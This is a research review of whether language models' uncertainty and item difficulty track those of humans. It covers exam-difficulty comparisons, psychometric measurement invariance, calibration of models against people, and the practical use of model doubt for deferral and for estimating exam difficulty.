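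Part of this result is arithmetic, although it looks like the confident disagreement that the missing poll analysis might reveal. Every picture has two possible labels, and the two classifiers it targets choose different ones, so any answer a person gives agrees with exactly one of them. Average agreement across the four classifiers must therefore be about 50 percent at every level of consensus, even when people are unanimous. The four overall figures average exactly 50.0 percent.

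Reznik and colleagues point out that no single classifier had to score 50 percent. In a simulation, a classifier whose probabilities matched people's choices scored 85.5 to 87.9 percent, which would have put the others below chance. People did not consistently side with any one of the four classifiers. That finding is informative about these classifiers, but narrower than chance agreement on unanimous pictures suggests.

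Classifiers that had no part in creating a picture give a better estimate of ordinary agreement. When the team tested each of the four on pictures aimed at the other three, agreement rose to between 64.6 and 72.0 percent. Seventeen further classifiers ranged from 60.7 to 73.2 percent and averaged 67.3 percent, while two people agreed 81.3 percent of the time. Without the forced average, the gap between people and models is much smaller but still there. The team broke agreement down by consensus only for the targeted classifiers, so it is unclear how the others did on unanimous pictures.

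These results are only weak evidence about language models. The team chose these pictures because they provoke confident disagreement, so they can't show how often such disagreement occurs on ordinary material. The targeted classifiers were also nearly certain of their labels on almost every picture, so there is hardly any model doubt to compare with people's. Unlike image classifiers, which learn from labelled photographs, language models learn from text that contains people's opinions and mistakes. That difference may help explain why language models choose students' most common errors more often than chance.

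However, the method would transfer well. Researchers could search a large pool of poll or exam questions for those on which two language models confidently choose different options, and see which model people side with. They should also test models that took no part in the search, because nothing would fix those models' average agreement with people. If those models were also confident but matched people no more often than chance on the questions with near-unanimous human answers, the disagreement would extend beyond the two models used to find the questions.

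## Does the match hold when models answer better than people?

A student and a small language model may find the same questions hard only because they know about equally little. Comparing students with stronger models tests this explanation. If it is right, the match should weaken as models become more accurate than students. If questions are hard for both for the same reasons, a model that outperforms students should make fewer mistakes but still make most of them on the questions that students find hardest.

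The Rasch model shows what the first outcome would look like. If three items have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, test-takers of ability 0 get them right 73, 50 and 27 percent of the time, and test-takers of ability 3 get them right 98, 95 and 88 percent of the time. The order is the same, but the gap between the easiest and hardest items shrinks from 46 percentage points to 10.

There is little direct evidence on doubt. Moore and colleagues found that model size had no consistent effect on uncertainty alignment, but their largest models had only 13 billion parameters. Researchers have studied difficulty much more.

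### The ceiling effect

A model that is right and certain on every item has zero entropy on every item. Its doubt doesn't vary, so its correlation with human doubt is undefined. Difficulty also stops varying when every model solves every item. This ceiling effect weakens correlations well before models reach a perfect score.

Suppose 21 equally able models each answer a large set of items once. The items are exactly as difficult for the models as for students, and their difficulties follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The students all have ability 0, and there are so many that their results contain no noise. If the models also have ability 0, the shares of models and students who get each item right correlate at about 0.90. If the models have ability 4, they get 97 percent of the items right, and the correlation drops to about 0.53. With unlimited attempts, the rank correlation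 would be 1, but the ordinary correlation would rise only to 0.79 because nearly all the remaining variation comes from the few hardest items.

A weak correlation from strong models is therefore ambiguous, and many models are now strong enough for this to matter. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites results that put strong general-purpose models at the 95th to 99th percentile of US pupils in mathematics and reading. Using harder items, more attempts or the model's probabilities reduces the problem. Probabilities help because a model may answer two questions correctly but assign 0.99 to one answer and 0.70 to the other.

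### Twenty-one models on four exams

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, ran the largest comparison with real exam results. They tested 21 models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-5, on 667 questions from the US medical licensing exam, 793 Cambridge reading questions, and 2,723 questions from the SAT, the US college admission test. They first showed each model the questions with their correct answers and asked how difficult each one was. Then they had the models answer the questions, used a Rasch model to estimate each question's difficulty from the right and wrong answers, and compared these estimates with the difficulties for students.

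| Exam | Models' estimates, average correlation with student difficulty | Difficulty fitted to models' answers, correlation with student difficulty | Items that over 90% of models solved | Same share among students' hardest third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing | 0.13 | 0.13 | 75.6% | 70.4% |
| Cambridge reading | 0.30 | 0.31 | 35.6% | 22.1% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.29 | 0.30 | 45.5% | 25.5% |
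| SAT mathematics | 0.41 | 0.39 | 54.6% | 32.2% |

Li and colleagues write that the difficulties fitted to models' answers match students even worse than the models' estimates do, but in their results both correlations average 0.28. Only the stronger models' estimates match students better than the fitted difficulties do, such as GPT-4.1's, which average 0.44. A better argument for their conclusion is that the fitted difficulties pool all 21 models, while the estimates come from one model at a time, and pooling improves estimates too. Averaging the 14 best models' estimates raised the correlation on SAT mathematics from 0.56 to 0.66, although the team used the students' results to choose those models.

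They also emphasize the last column, where nearly all the models solved 70.4 percent of the medical questions in the students' hardest third. The figure for all the medical questions was 75.6 percent, so the questions students found hardest were only slightly harder for the models. The other three exams show more shared difficulty. On those, questions in the hardest third were roughly 40 percent less likely than the average question to be solved by nearly all the models. The opposite mismatch is rare, since most models failed at most 1.3 percent of the questions in the students' easiest third.

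The ceiling explains only part of the weak medical result. Even if all the saturated questions tied exactly, a perfect match on the rest could still give a rank correlation of 0.75. The Cambridge result is more informative because the models averaged about 76 percent correct, which leaves plenty of mistakes to rank, and the correlation was still only 0.31.

Two other comparisons found weak matches, well below the ceiling. In *RIDE*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 2,000 mathematics problems to 35 models that scored between 13 and 95 percent. Difficulties estimated from the models' answers correlated at 0.34 with ratings based on a human standard for competition problems. A language model may have assigned those ratings, so the correlation is poor evidence about students. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used leaderboard results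 from more than 4,000 models on each of six benchmarks, which removes most of the noise on the model side. The estimated difficulties had little or no correlation with most human measures, such as school grade. The number of reasoning steps correlated at 0.49 with difficulty for models on one set of mathematics problems and at −0.08 on another. However, these measures are labels and counts rather than people's test results, and a question written for older pupils isn't always harder than one for younger pupils.

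### Models that agree with one another

In the exam comparison, the models' estimates of difficulty agreed more with one another than with the students' results, and the stronger models agreed most. Li and colleagues call this a "machine consensus", but it concerns the models' ratings, which do not necessarily reflect their own mistakes. The ratings also clustered at the easy end of the scale, as Wang and colleagues found with GPT-5.4.

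A model's ratings are a poor guide to which questions the model itself will get wrong. Between a question it got wrong and one it got right, a model rates the one it got wrong higher only 56 percent of the time on average, where chance is 50 percent. GPT-5 did best, at 67 percent. Models are also poor at judging which items separate strong test-takers from weak ones. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* reports a correlation of 0.129 between GPT-5.5's estimates of how well items do this and the real values.

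Models tend to fail on the same items. In *RELIC* (2025), where a model decides whether a string of symbols follows a given grammar, most models found the same grammars and strings hard. The exceptions were GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 mini, which resembled each other more than they resembled the other models. Both tended to call any string valid. Models can therefore agree because they share a habit of answering, as well as because they find the same items hard.

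The match may also weaken among the strongest models. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tests 12 models on everyday questions that contain a trap. The five pairs of models that failed together most often were all weaker open-weight models, and Claude Opus 4.7 was in all five of the least similar pairs. This is partly because a model that rarely fails will seldom fail together with another.

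In the word puzzles of *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), models missed "data", "papa" and "toon" more than 92 percent of the time, although people find these words easy. Yet the stronger commercial models in the same experiment followed human difficulty more closely than the weaker ones did. We would expect the opposite if the match depended on models and people having similar skill.

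### Where models have matched people more closely

The best-known favourable result comes from an earlier generation of models. Liu, Bhandari and Pardos (2024), in *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation*, had six models answer 20 college algebra questions 150 times each. Question difficulties estimated from GPT-3.5's answers had a correlation of 0.83 with those for US undergraduates, and GPT-4's had a correlation of 0.72. The rank correlation was 0.87 for GPT-3.5, almost as high as the 0.89 for a sample of 50 undergraduates. This comparison favours the students because they were also part of the full group that set the standard. With only 20 questions, a correlation of 0.83 is compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.61 to 0.93.

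A match may require similar skill, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were about as good at algebra as the undergraduates, but similar skill evidently isn't enough. Llama 3 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, with an average ability of 0.37 against 0.27 on the students' scale, yet its difficulties correlated with the students' at just 0.18.

Säuberli and colleagues used probabilities, which are less affected by the ceiling. For each question, they compared the probability that a model gave the correct answer with the share of students who chose it. The 18 instruction-tuned models had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the questions came from the Cambridge reading tests and from US school assessments in reading, history and economics. The match was closest on the easiest level of the Cambridge tests, where correlations ran from 0.32 to 0.56. Correlations on the US questions were mostly weaker and varied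 widely between grades. Some were negative on fourth-grade history questions, meaning that those models tended to give the correct answer a higher probability when the question was harder for children.

The match was never strong, but model size and family had no clear effect on it. This is some of the best evidence on whether the match fades, since the largest model had well over 100 times as many parameters as the smallest. After temperature scaling, larger models came closer to the students' full response distributions, but only a few very large ones, on one set of questions, beat a simple baseline that predicted the same distribution for every question.

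The match looks better on sentences that are hard to parse. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* ranks seven kinds of sentence by how often people understood them, and does the same for 31 models. The correlation between the human and model rankings rose with model size and reached 0.93 for OpenAI's o4-mini. But it rests on only seven ranks, and the correlation calculated from the published accuracies is only about 0.69 for GPT-5, a stronger model, at low reasoning effort. People also did worse on the difficult sentences than on simpler versions of them. Models showed the same gap unless they were too weak to understand either version or strong enough to understand both, and GPT-5 got one kind of difficult sentence right every time.

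*HUME* (2025) compares people and nine language models on 19 combinations of task and language. The rank correlation was 0.52, with no sign that stronger models matched people more or less closely. This correlation is across whole tasks, so it can't show whether people and models struggle with the same items.

### Simulating students who lack a skill

In the exam comparison by Li and colleagues, telling a model to act like a weak student usually changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. Zhou and colleagues described each simulated pupil more specifically, listing which of five skills, such as borrowing from a whole number, the pupil had and which they lacked. They used 15 fraction-subtraction problems that require these skills and that 536 pupils had solved.

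When the researchers asked the models to predict a typical pupil's answers without these descriptions, Gemini 3.0 Flash in its reasoning mode solved nearly everything, and its item difficulties had a rank correlation of 0.24 with the pupils'. The correlation rose to 0.86 when the researchers gave each simulated pupil each skill with a probability of one half, and to 0.90 when the mix of skills matched the real pupils. Gemini 3.1 Pro's correlation rose from 0.66 to 0.89. The descriptions didn't help every model. With the realistic mix of skills, Qwen 3.5 27B's correlation fell from 0.54 to 0.48, and the larger Qwen model's barely changed.

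The 0.86 is easy to overinterpret. If simulated pupils each have a one-half chance of having each skill, and fail any problem that requires a skill they lack, half will solve a problem that needs one skill, a quarter one that needs two, and an eighth one that needs three. The order of difficulty then follows from the number of skills each problem needs, which human experts identified in advance. A model that follows its instructions will reproduce that order whether or not any of the problems are hard for it.

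### Why the results disagree

The high correlations come from narrow tests. Linear equations and fraction problems differ mainly in how many steps they take, and extra steps make a problem harder for almost anyone. A medical exam depends more on which facts a test-taker has come across, and models have read far more than students have. This fits the gap between SAT mathematics and the medical exam, but subject doesn't reliably predict how close the match will be. Säuberli and colleagues found their closest match in reading, where Li and colleagues found only a middling one.

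The models' range of ability also matters. GPT-3.5 got enough algebra wrong to produce a ranking, while most of the 21 models solved most of the medical questions. But a wide range does not guarantee a match, as the 35 models in *RIDE* show.

The third difference is whether models were scored by their probabilities or by whether their answers were right. A single model's probabilities matched students at 0.32 to 0.56 on the easiest Cambridge questions, while right and wrong answers pooled from 21 models matched at 0.31 on Cambridge questions of all levels. The models and the selection of questions also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the ceiling effect would produce this pattern. Some of the weaker results may therefore improve if researchers score the same models by probability.

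### Measurement invariance

Correlations between two orders of difficulty leave out something that psychometricians usually check first, which is whether an item works in the same way for both groups. An item has measurement invariance if people with the same underlying trait have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to:

F(X | ξ, group) = F(X | ξ)

Here X is the answer, ξ is the trait (such as mathematical ability) and F is the distribution of answers. An item that breaks this rule shows differential item functioning. For example, a word problem about cricket scores might break it if pupils who know cricket solve the problem more often than pupils who are equally good at maths but don't know the game.

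The comparison is between test-takers of equal ability, so a model doesn't break the rule just by scoring far above students. Conversely, two groups can have the same average score and nearly the same order of difficulty even though many items function differently. Suppose the difficulties of ten items for students run from −2.25 to 2.25 in steps of 0.5, and that six are equally difficult for models while the other four differ by 1.2.

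| Item, in students' order | Difficulty for students | Difficulty for models | Students of ability 0 who get it right | Models of ability 0 that get it right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3rd | −1.25 | −0.05 | 78% | 51% |
| 5th | −0.25 | −1.45 | 56% | 81% |
| 6th | 0.25 | 1.45 | 44% | 19% |
| 8th | 1.25 | 0.05 | 22% | 49% |

Students and models of ability 0 both get five of the ten items right on average, and the item difficulties for the two groups have a rank correlation of 0.90. But on four items, the two groups' success rates differ by about 25 percentage points.

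If every question followed the Rasch model with the same difficulty for students and models, the order of difficulty would be the same for both, apart from noise and the ceiling. The correlation of 0.31 on the Cambridge questions is far too low for those two factors to explain, so many of the questions must function differently for models.

Song and Hong (2026) provide a real case in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, though it comes from a questionnaire, not an exam. They compared 6,245 Korean adults with 1,300 fictional people played by gpt-oss-120b, on 14 questions about whether they could do things like send a file without help. Relative to the other questions, the two about scanning for malware were 1.8 logits harder for gpt-oss-120b. A logit is the unit of difficulty in the Rasch model, and a shift of 1.8 divides the odds by about six. On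 the other 12 questions, gpt-oss-120b's answers were more regular than the Rasch model predicts. It also almost never chose "not at all". Among people over 60 with a primary education or less, 86 percent gave that answer to every question about personal computers, and none of the fictional people did.

Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of consistency, did not detect any of this. It is high when answers to different questions rise and fall together, and on the computer questions it was 0.94 for the model and 0.97 for the adults.

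Questions can even function differently for models when only the language changes. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares translated questions with the English originals. On average, 48.3 percent of the school arithmetic problems in one benchmark and 31.8 percent of the questions in MMLU functioned differently. The chance of a right answer shifted by about 22 percentage points on average.

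### Whether human tests can measure models

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, argue that a score on a human test doesn't have its usual meaning when a model takes the test. Psychologists choose and calibrate the items on a particular population, which doesn't include models. The trait being tested may not exist in models either. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which may produce a number even though the arm has no pulse. They think nobody should read such scores as evidence of human-like traits until researchers have shown invariance, meaning that the test measures the same trait in the same way in models and people.

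The evidence is strongest for personality tests. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment by Florian Dorner and colleagues that gave a standard questionnaire to three language models. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and their answers didn't fall into the five groups of related traits that human answers do. A mathematics problem has a correct answer, so a habit of agreeing is less likely to distort the results. The objection is still serious for exams, because students and models rank the questions so differently.

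Invariance is also hard to test when models are much better than people. If every model is above every student, no model and student have equal ability, so comparing the two groups requires extrapolation. The scale also has no natural zero, so a test that is uniformly easier for models can't be distinguished from one taken by more able models. Researchers have to assume that some items work alike in both groups and judge the rest against them. The choice of models also matters. Sühr and colleagues note that thousands of public models derive from a few originals, and in *RIDE* the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.34 to 0.28 when only Qwen models supplied the answers.

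The best reply is that a comparison doesn't need invariance if it makes no claim about a shared trait. Song and Hong use the human scale only as a fixed reference, to show where a model's answers depart from people's without assuming that both have the same trait. Uncertainty alignment can be read the same way, as a correlation between two observed quantities that holds even if the questions measure something different in a model. This reply works for describing the correlation, but invariance still matters to anyone who wants to explain it by shared reasons for doubt.

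### What this means for the three explanations

Exams give the measurement view little support. Every Cambridge question has four options, so differences in the number of options can't have produced the correlation of 0.31, and a ceiling can't create a match. But the view is right that a weaker match in stronger models isn't by itself a sign that they have become less like people, because the ceiling alone can make a perfect match look mediocre.

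If the same features make questions hard for both people and models, the order of difficulty should stay largely the same as models improve. Säuberli and colleagues found no effect of model size, which fits this, as do the narrow mathematics tests, where the number of steps is an obvious shared feature. But a correlation of about 0.3 accounts for only a tenth of the variation. On broad exams, most of what makes a question hard for students must not affect models in the same way. Puzzle results show this too. In *The Shared Word*, Aya Expanse 32B solved 47 percent of the Dutch word puzzles for which all three human judgements were right and 18 percent of those for which all three were wrong, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved most of the second group as well.

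The strong form of the representation view fits the evidence least well, because items should function alike for models and people if both find them difficult for the same reasons. The best evidence for this view comes from garden-path sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", which lead a reader to a wrong first interpretation. At low reasoning effort, GPT-5 correctly answered 46.8 percent of questions about such sentences, against 93.7 percent for the other difficult structures, and more reasoning removed most of the gap. People who saw each word for 400 milliseconds also had little chance to reconsider their first interpretation.

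The weaker form of the claim, that models have stored information about what people find hard, doesn't require a model to struggle, so it can hold however capable models become. It held in the probe experiments, where the signal for student difficulty stayed readable while the signal for the model's own failures diverged from it. Models' stated estimates of difficulty are less impressive. GPT-5's estimates had an average correlation of 0.34 with student difficulty, below GPT-4.1's 0.44, although averaging over prompts that described weak, average and strong students raised GPT-5's correlation to 0.47.

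None of these experiments measures how doubt changes as models improve. Opinion polls would suit that test best, because they have no right answers and a more capable model has no reason to become certain about all of them. Researchers could put the same poll questions to successive models from one family, compare normalised entropies among questions with the same number of options, and report how much each model's entropy varies across questions. If the correlation between model and human entropy fell while that variation stayed the same, the ceiling could not explain the drop.

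## What a model's doubt is worth in use

If a model's doubt rises and falls with people's, it might help users judge when to trust the model, help an organisation choose which items to pass to a person, and help an exam board estimate how hard a question is before any student sees it. These uses have different requirements, so a correlation that is good enough for one may be useless for another.

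### Human-like doubt and being right

Moore and colleagues argue that people could interpret a model's doubt more easily if it resembled human doubt, because they could apply what they already know about how unsure people behave. This is plausible, but they have not tested it on users. Doubt that is easy to interpret can also still mislead. If 90 percent of people choose the same wrong answer to a question, a model with perfectly human-like doubt will show as little doubt as they do.

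A user deciding whether to trust a model's answer needs the model's confidence to track its accuracy. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes calibration from sensitivity, which is whether a model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. A model that is 70 percent confident in every answer and right 70 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user find its mistakes.

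In August 2025 Moore and colleagues tested whether the measures that had matched human doubt on polls also tracked accuracy on MMLU. They mainly correlated each measure with whether the answer was right, which is closer to a test of sensitivity than of calibration. Choice entropy did best, with mild to moderate correlations for nearly all models and subjects. By most other measures, the instruction-tuned Mistral 0.1 7B was slightly more likely to be right when it was less sure.

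Their second test compares how often each letter is the right answer with how often the model chooses that letter, separately for questions where the model is confident and questions where it isn't. This test is harder to interpret, because a model could match the letter counts perfectly and still get every question wrong. Moore and colleagues conclude that calibration on MMLU was weak but statistically significant, which seems fair.

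### Comparing people and models on calibration

The May 2026 results look much better. On the Coane general-knowledge questions, every model had a calibration error of about 0.1 or less on at least one measure. Moore and colleagues calculated an error for the older adults who had answered the same questions, getting 0.226 from the entropy of the adults' answers and 0.210 from their response times. Moore and colleagues conclude that models tend to be better calibrated than people.

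The figures for models and people aren't comparable, because the team used different formulas. For models, they used a binned calibration error, in which errors in opposite directions within a bin cancel out. For people, they averaged the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy on each question, so errors don't cancel.

Suppose people's confidence is 0.7 on two questions, and 50 percent get the first right and 90 percent the second. The binned error is zero, because average accuracy is also 0.7, but the question-by-question error is 0.2. On the same data, the question-by-question error can never be lower than the binned error. It would also penalize a model heavily. If a model is 70 percent confident in every answer and right 70 percent of the time, its confidence is off by 0.3 when it is right and 0.7 when it is wrong, for an average error of 0.42.

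Human confidence is also inferred, because *A database of general knowledge question performance in older adults* (Coane and Umanath, 2021) reports accuracy and response times for each question, not confidence ratings. If confidence is one minus normalised entropy, a group that splits 70/10/10/10 has a confidence of only 0.32. If the 70 percent are right, the group counts as underconfident by 0.38, however sure its members felt. Models' entropies have the same problem, but each model was also judged on its best result from more than a dozen measures, while people were judged on only two. Binning the human data the same way would be a simple first correction.

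A live quiz gave the opposite result. In *GRACE*, Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025) wrote 243 questions whose clues gradually become easier, and had teams of people compete against GPT-4, GPT-4o and Mistral 7B to interrupt with the answer. People were less accurate than the models but generally better calibrated, while the models often interrupted too early with a wrong answer. The comparison favours people, because the question writers could see GPT-3.5's guesses and revised their clues to mislead it, and the organisers encouraged clues that drew confident wrong guesses. It is therefore unclear whether people or models are better calibrated on ordinary questions.

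It can be a fault for a model's confidence to resemble people's. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models to state their confidence on six sets of questions. On average, the models were 88 percent confident and right 79 percent of the time. Like people, they were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones. When the models had to guess a person's age at death to within one year, their average confidence was 34.2 percent and their actual chance of success was 9.6 percent. When the guess only had to be within 20 years, the figures were 80.5 and 92.0 percent. A user who already discounts people's confidence on hard questions might correct for this, but one who takes the model's confidence at face value will trust it too much on the tasks where it is weakest.

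### What users see

Most users never see a model's probabilities. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 participants questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. With the models' default explanations, participants' estimates were much less well calibrated than the models' own probabilities.

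Participants were also worse than the models at telling right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the models' probabilities were higher for the right one 75 to 78 percent of the time. Participants' estimates were higher for the right one only 59 to 60 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at spotting errors.

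Phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered participants' confidence. Both gaps narrowed when Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's probability, though no participant used a model that consistently worded its doubt this way. Still, the result suggests that plain wording matters more to users than whether a model's hidden entropies resemble people's.

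Intuitions about people may not carry over to machines. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, participants judged how confident people and AI systems were in their choices. Participants' prior beliefs about an agent's ability affected how confident they thought it was, even when performance was identical.

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) comes closest to testing whether users benefit when an AI's confidence matches their own. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile. They then saw an AI's probability that the card was red and could change their guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated in three groups, but its confidence was better aligned with the participants' in two of them. When participants' first guess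 was poor, those two groups switched to the better colour at least 15 percentage points more often than the third. However, the researchers varied alignment by changing which cards participants saw, so the groups also had evidence of different quality. In a fourth group, they adjusted the AI's probabilities instead, and the improvement was only about 2 percentage points.

In the game, "alignment" means that whenever the person and the AI both become more confident in red, red is at least as likely as before. This differs from uncertainty alignment, because a person who is 90 percent sure of red and an AI that is 90 percent sure of black have the same amount of doubt but favor opposite colors. The game therefore supports a claim that is related to the one Moore and colleagues make but different from it.

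A follow-up paper, *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026), shows why this kind of alignment would help people learn when to rely on an AI. It proves that with perfect alignment, a person needs only one threshold for each level of their own confidence, and should act when the AI's confidence is above it. With 4 levels of human confidence and 100 of AI confidence, the person has to learn 4 thresholds, whereas without alignment the right decision could differ for each of the 400 combinations.

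The cause of uncertainty alignment determines what a user can conclude from it. If the number of options produces it, high doubt may mean only that the list was long. If features of the question produce it, high doubt is a reason to check for ambiguity or obscure facts. If people and models represent the question similarly, the user could also ask the model which considerations conflict and expect to recognise them. The model's answer is no more likely to be right under any of the three explanations, so users still need evidence of accuracy on their task.

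### Handing doubtful items to a person

Suppose a model answers 100 items and is unsure on 20, which it passes to people. People are right on 90 percent of all 100 items, so one might expect them to get 18 of the 20 right. But if human and model doubt match, these are likely to be items that people find hard too. Suppose people are right on only 60 percent of them, or 12, and on 78 of the other 80. The benefit of handing the items over is

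gain = items handed over × (people's accuracy on them − model's accuracy on them)

If people get 12 of the 20 items right and the model would have got 10, handing the items over gains 2 right answers, not the 8 expected from the overall figure. If the model would have got 12 right, handing them over wastes people's time, and if it would have got 14 right, handing them over makes the result worse.

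Who should review the items a model is unsure about also depends on why its doubt matches people's. If a question is ambiguous, a second opinion from an ordinary person adds little, and it would be better to clarify the wording. If people waver between the same options as the model for the same reasons, they may repeat its mistakes, so the items should go to a specialist who knows something most people don't. If doubt depends mainly on the number of options, it doesn't identify hard items.

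In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, an April 2026 experiment on educational assessment, three experts judged whether students had met 2,100 criteria in conversations about mathematics. They were unanimous on 1,887 and split two to one on 213. A single expert matches the majority on 96.6 percent of all decisions but, by definition, on only two thirds of the split ones. Anyone who sends the split decisions to one more expert should therefore expect a much lower rate of agreement than the overall figure.

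The three small commercial models were less confident on the split decisions. The drop in Cohen's d, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread, was 0.53 for Gemini Lite, 0.69 for GPT Nano and 1.16 for Claude Haiku. Confidence was also lower on decisions that took the experts longer, with correlations from −0.18 to −0.43.

The experiment then simulated a cascade, in which each small model passed its least confident decisions to a larger model from the same company. In the table, κ is Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the experts' majority, corrected for chance. The saving is relative to using the large model for every decision.

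| Models | Passed on | κ, small model alone | κ, cascade | κ, large model alone | κ, large model on the decisions passed on | Cost saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 7% | 0.783 | 0.802 | 0.819 | 0.471 | 76% |
| GPT | 47% | 0.677 | 0.763 | 0.770 | 0.669 | 49% |
| Gemini | 13% | 0.740 | 0.783 | 0.810 | 0.513 | 81% |

The Claude cascade closed about half the gap between the small and large models by passing only 139 decisions to the large model. Gemini Lite gave only three confidence values, too few to choose well which decisions to pass on, and its cascade was significantly worse than the large model alone.

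But the large models scored much lower on the decisions they received than they did overall, as in the 100-item example. Some of this drop may come from the reference answers, which are less certain where experts disagree.

Confidence was also a poor guide to which answers were right within the split decisions. A right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one only 51 to 62 percent of the time, compared with 72 to 88 percent on unanimous decisions. The models' confidence could therefore help people find disputed cases, but it was little help in deciding which of the models' answers to those cases to trust.

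*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* warns that a surface feature, such as a long conversation, could lower a model's confidence and slow the experts down. This hardly matters for a cascade, provided that new conversations resemble the old ones. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) also suggests that stated confidence depends largely on the item. A model's estimate of difficulty predicted another model's performance about as well as it predicted the model's own. An organisation that lets the most confident of several models answer may therefore gain less than it expects.

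### When different doubt is more useful

Moore and colleagues also suggest that people and models with different doubts could cover each other's weaknesses. For example, if people were right on 19 of the 20 items that the model found doubtful, giving those items to people would add 9 right answers instead of 2.

In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested teams of humans and language models on 100 pairs of neuroscience abstracts. One abstract in each pair was real, and the other had altered results. A regression combined the judgements of 171 experts with those of three Llama 2 models, giving more weight to confident judgements. To illustrate the principle, suppose a model is 70 percent sure of one abstract and an expert is 90 percent sure of the other. If both are calibrated and their errors are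 independent, the combined odds are 9 to 2.33 in favour of the expert's choice, a probability of about 79 percent.

The experts were less accurate than the models, but adding them improved every team of models. The experts had difficulty with different items than the models did, while the models were more similar to one another. When Yáñez and colleagues ignored confidence and used only the choices, adding people no longer always helped. On a separate task with distorted photographs, though, ignoring confidence made no difference to teams of people and machines.

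A model's doubt must therefore track its errors as well as differ from people's doubt. Suppose a model is right on 86 of the 100 items and its doubt is random. The 20 items it hands over will be no harder than the rest on average, and people who are 90 percent accurate will add less than one right answer on average. Yáñez and colleagues point out that people will also add little if the model is almost never wrong. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the gain could be much smaller with a current model.

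These results are consistent with the card game. Even if an expert's doubts and a model's are uncorrelated, the chance of an outcome can still rise with each one's confidence in it, which satisfies the game's definition of alignment. This combination is better for teamwork than matching doubt, but the model has to show its confidence, since users couldn't tell from their own doubt when it was unsure.

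### Estimating exam difficulty

An exam board can fit a regression to past questions, using a model's doubt to predict the share of students who answer correctly, and apply it to new questions. People and models don't need to be unsure for the same reason. Even a correlation caused by sentence length would be useful if it stayed the same for the new questions.

The correlation has to be strong. With a correlation of r, the typical prediction error is √(1 − r²) times the error from always predicting the average. That is a reduction of only 5 percent when r = 0.3 and 13 percent when r = 0.5. Moore and colleagues found only sporadic correlations on Cambridge exam questions, so an exam board would probably need to add other predictors, as earlier work on student results did.

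The prediction fails when the cause of the correlation changes. If it came from differences in the number of options, it would disappear once the board gave every question four. If it came from specialised vocabulary, it might not survive a new syllabus. A new model can break it too. Suppose a board's formula is

predicted share correct = 0.9 − 0.4 × model's normalised entropy

On one question the old model has an entropy of 0.5, so the prediction is 70 percent. A stronger model has an entropy of 0.1, and the prediction rises to 86 percent, though the question is no easier for students. The board can correct a uniform shift by refitting the formula, but it can't recover the order of difficulty if the new model is almost certain of every answer.

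A board could keep using the same version of an open-weight model and include some questions with known student results in each new batch. Thirty such questions would be too few, because an observed correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.17 to 0.73, and a serious decline could go unnoticed. With 200 questions, the range narrows to between 0.39 and 0.60.
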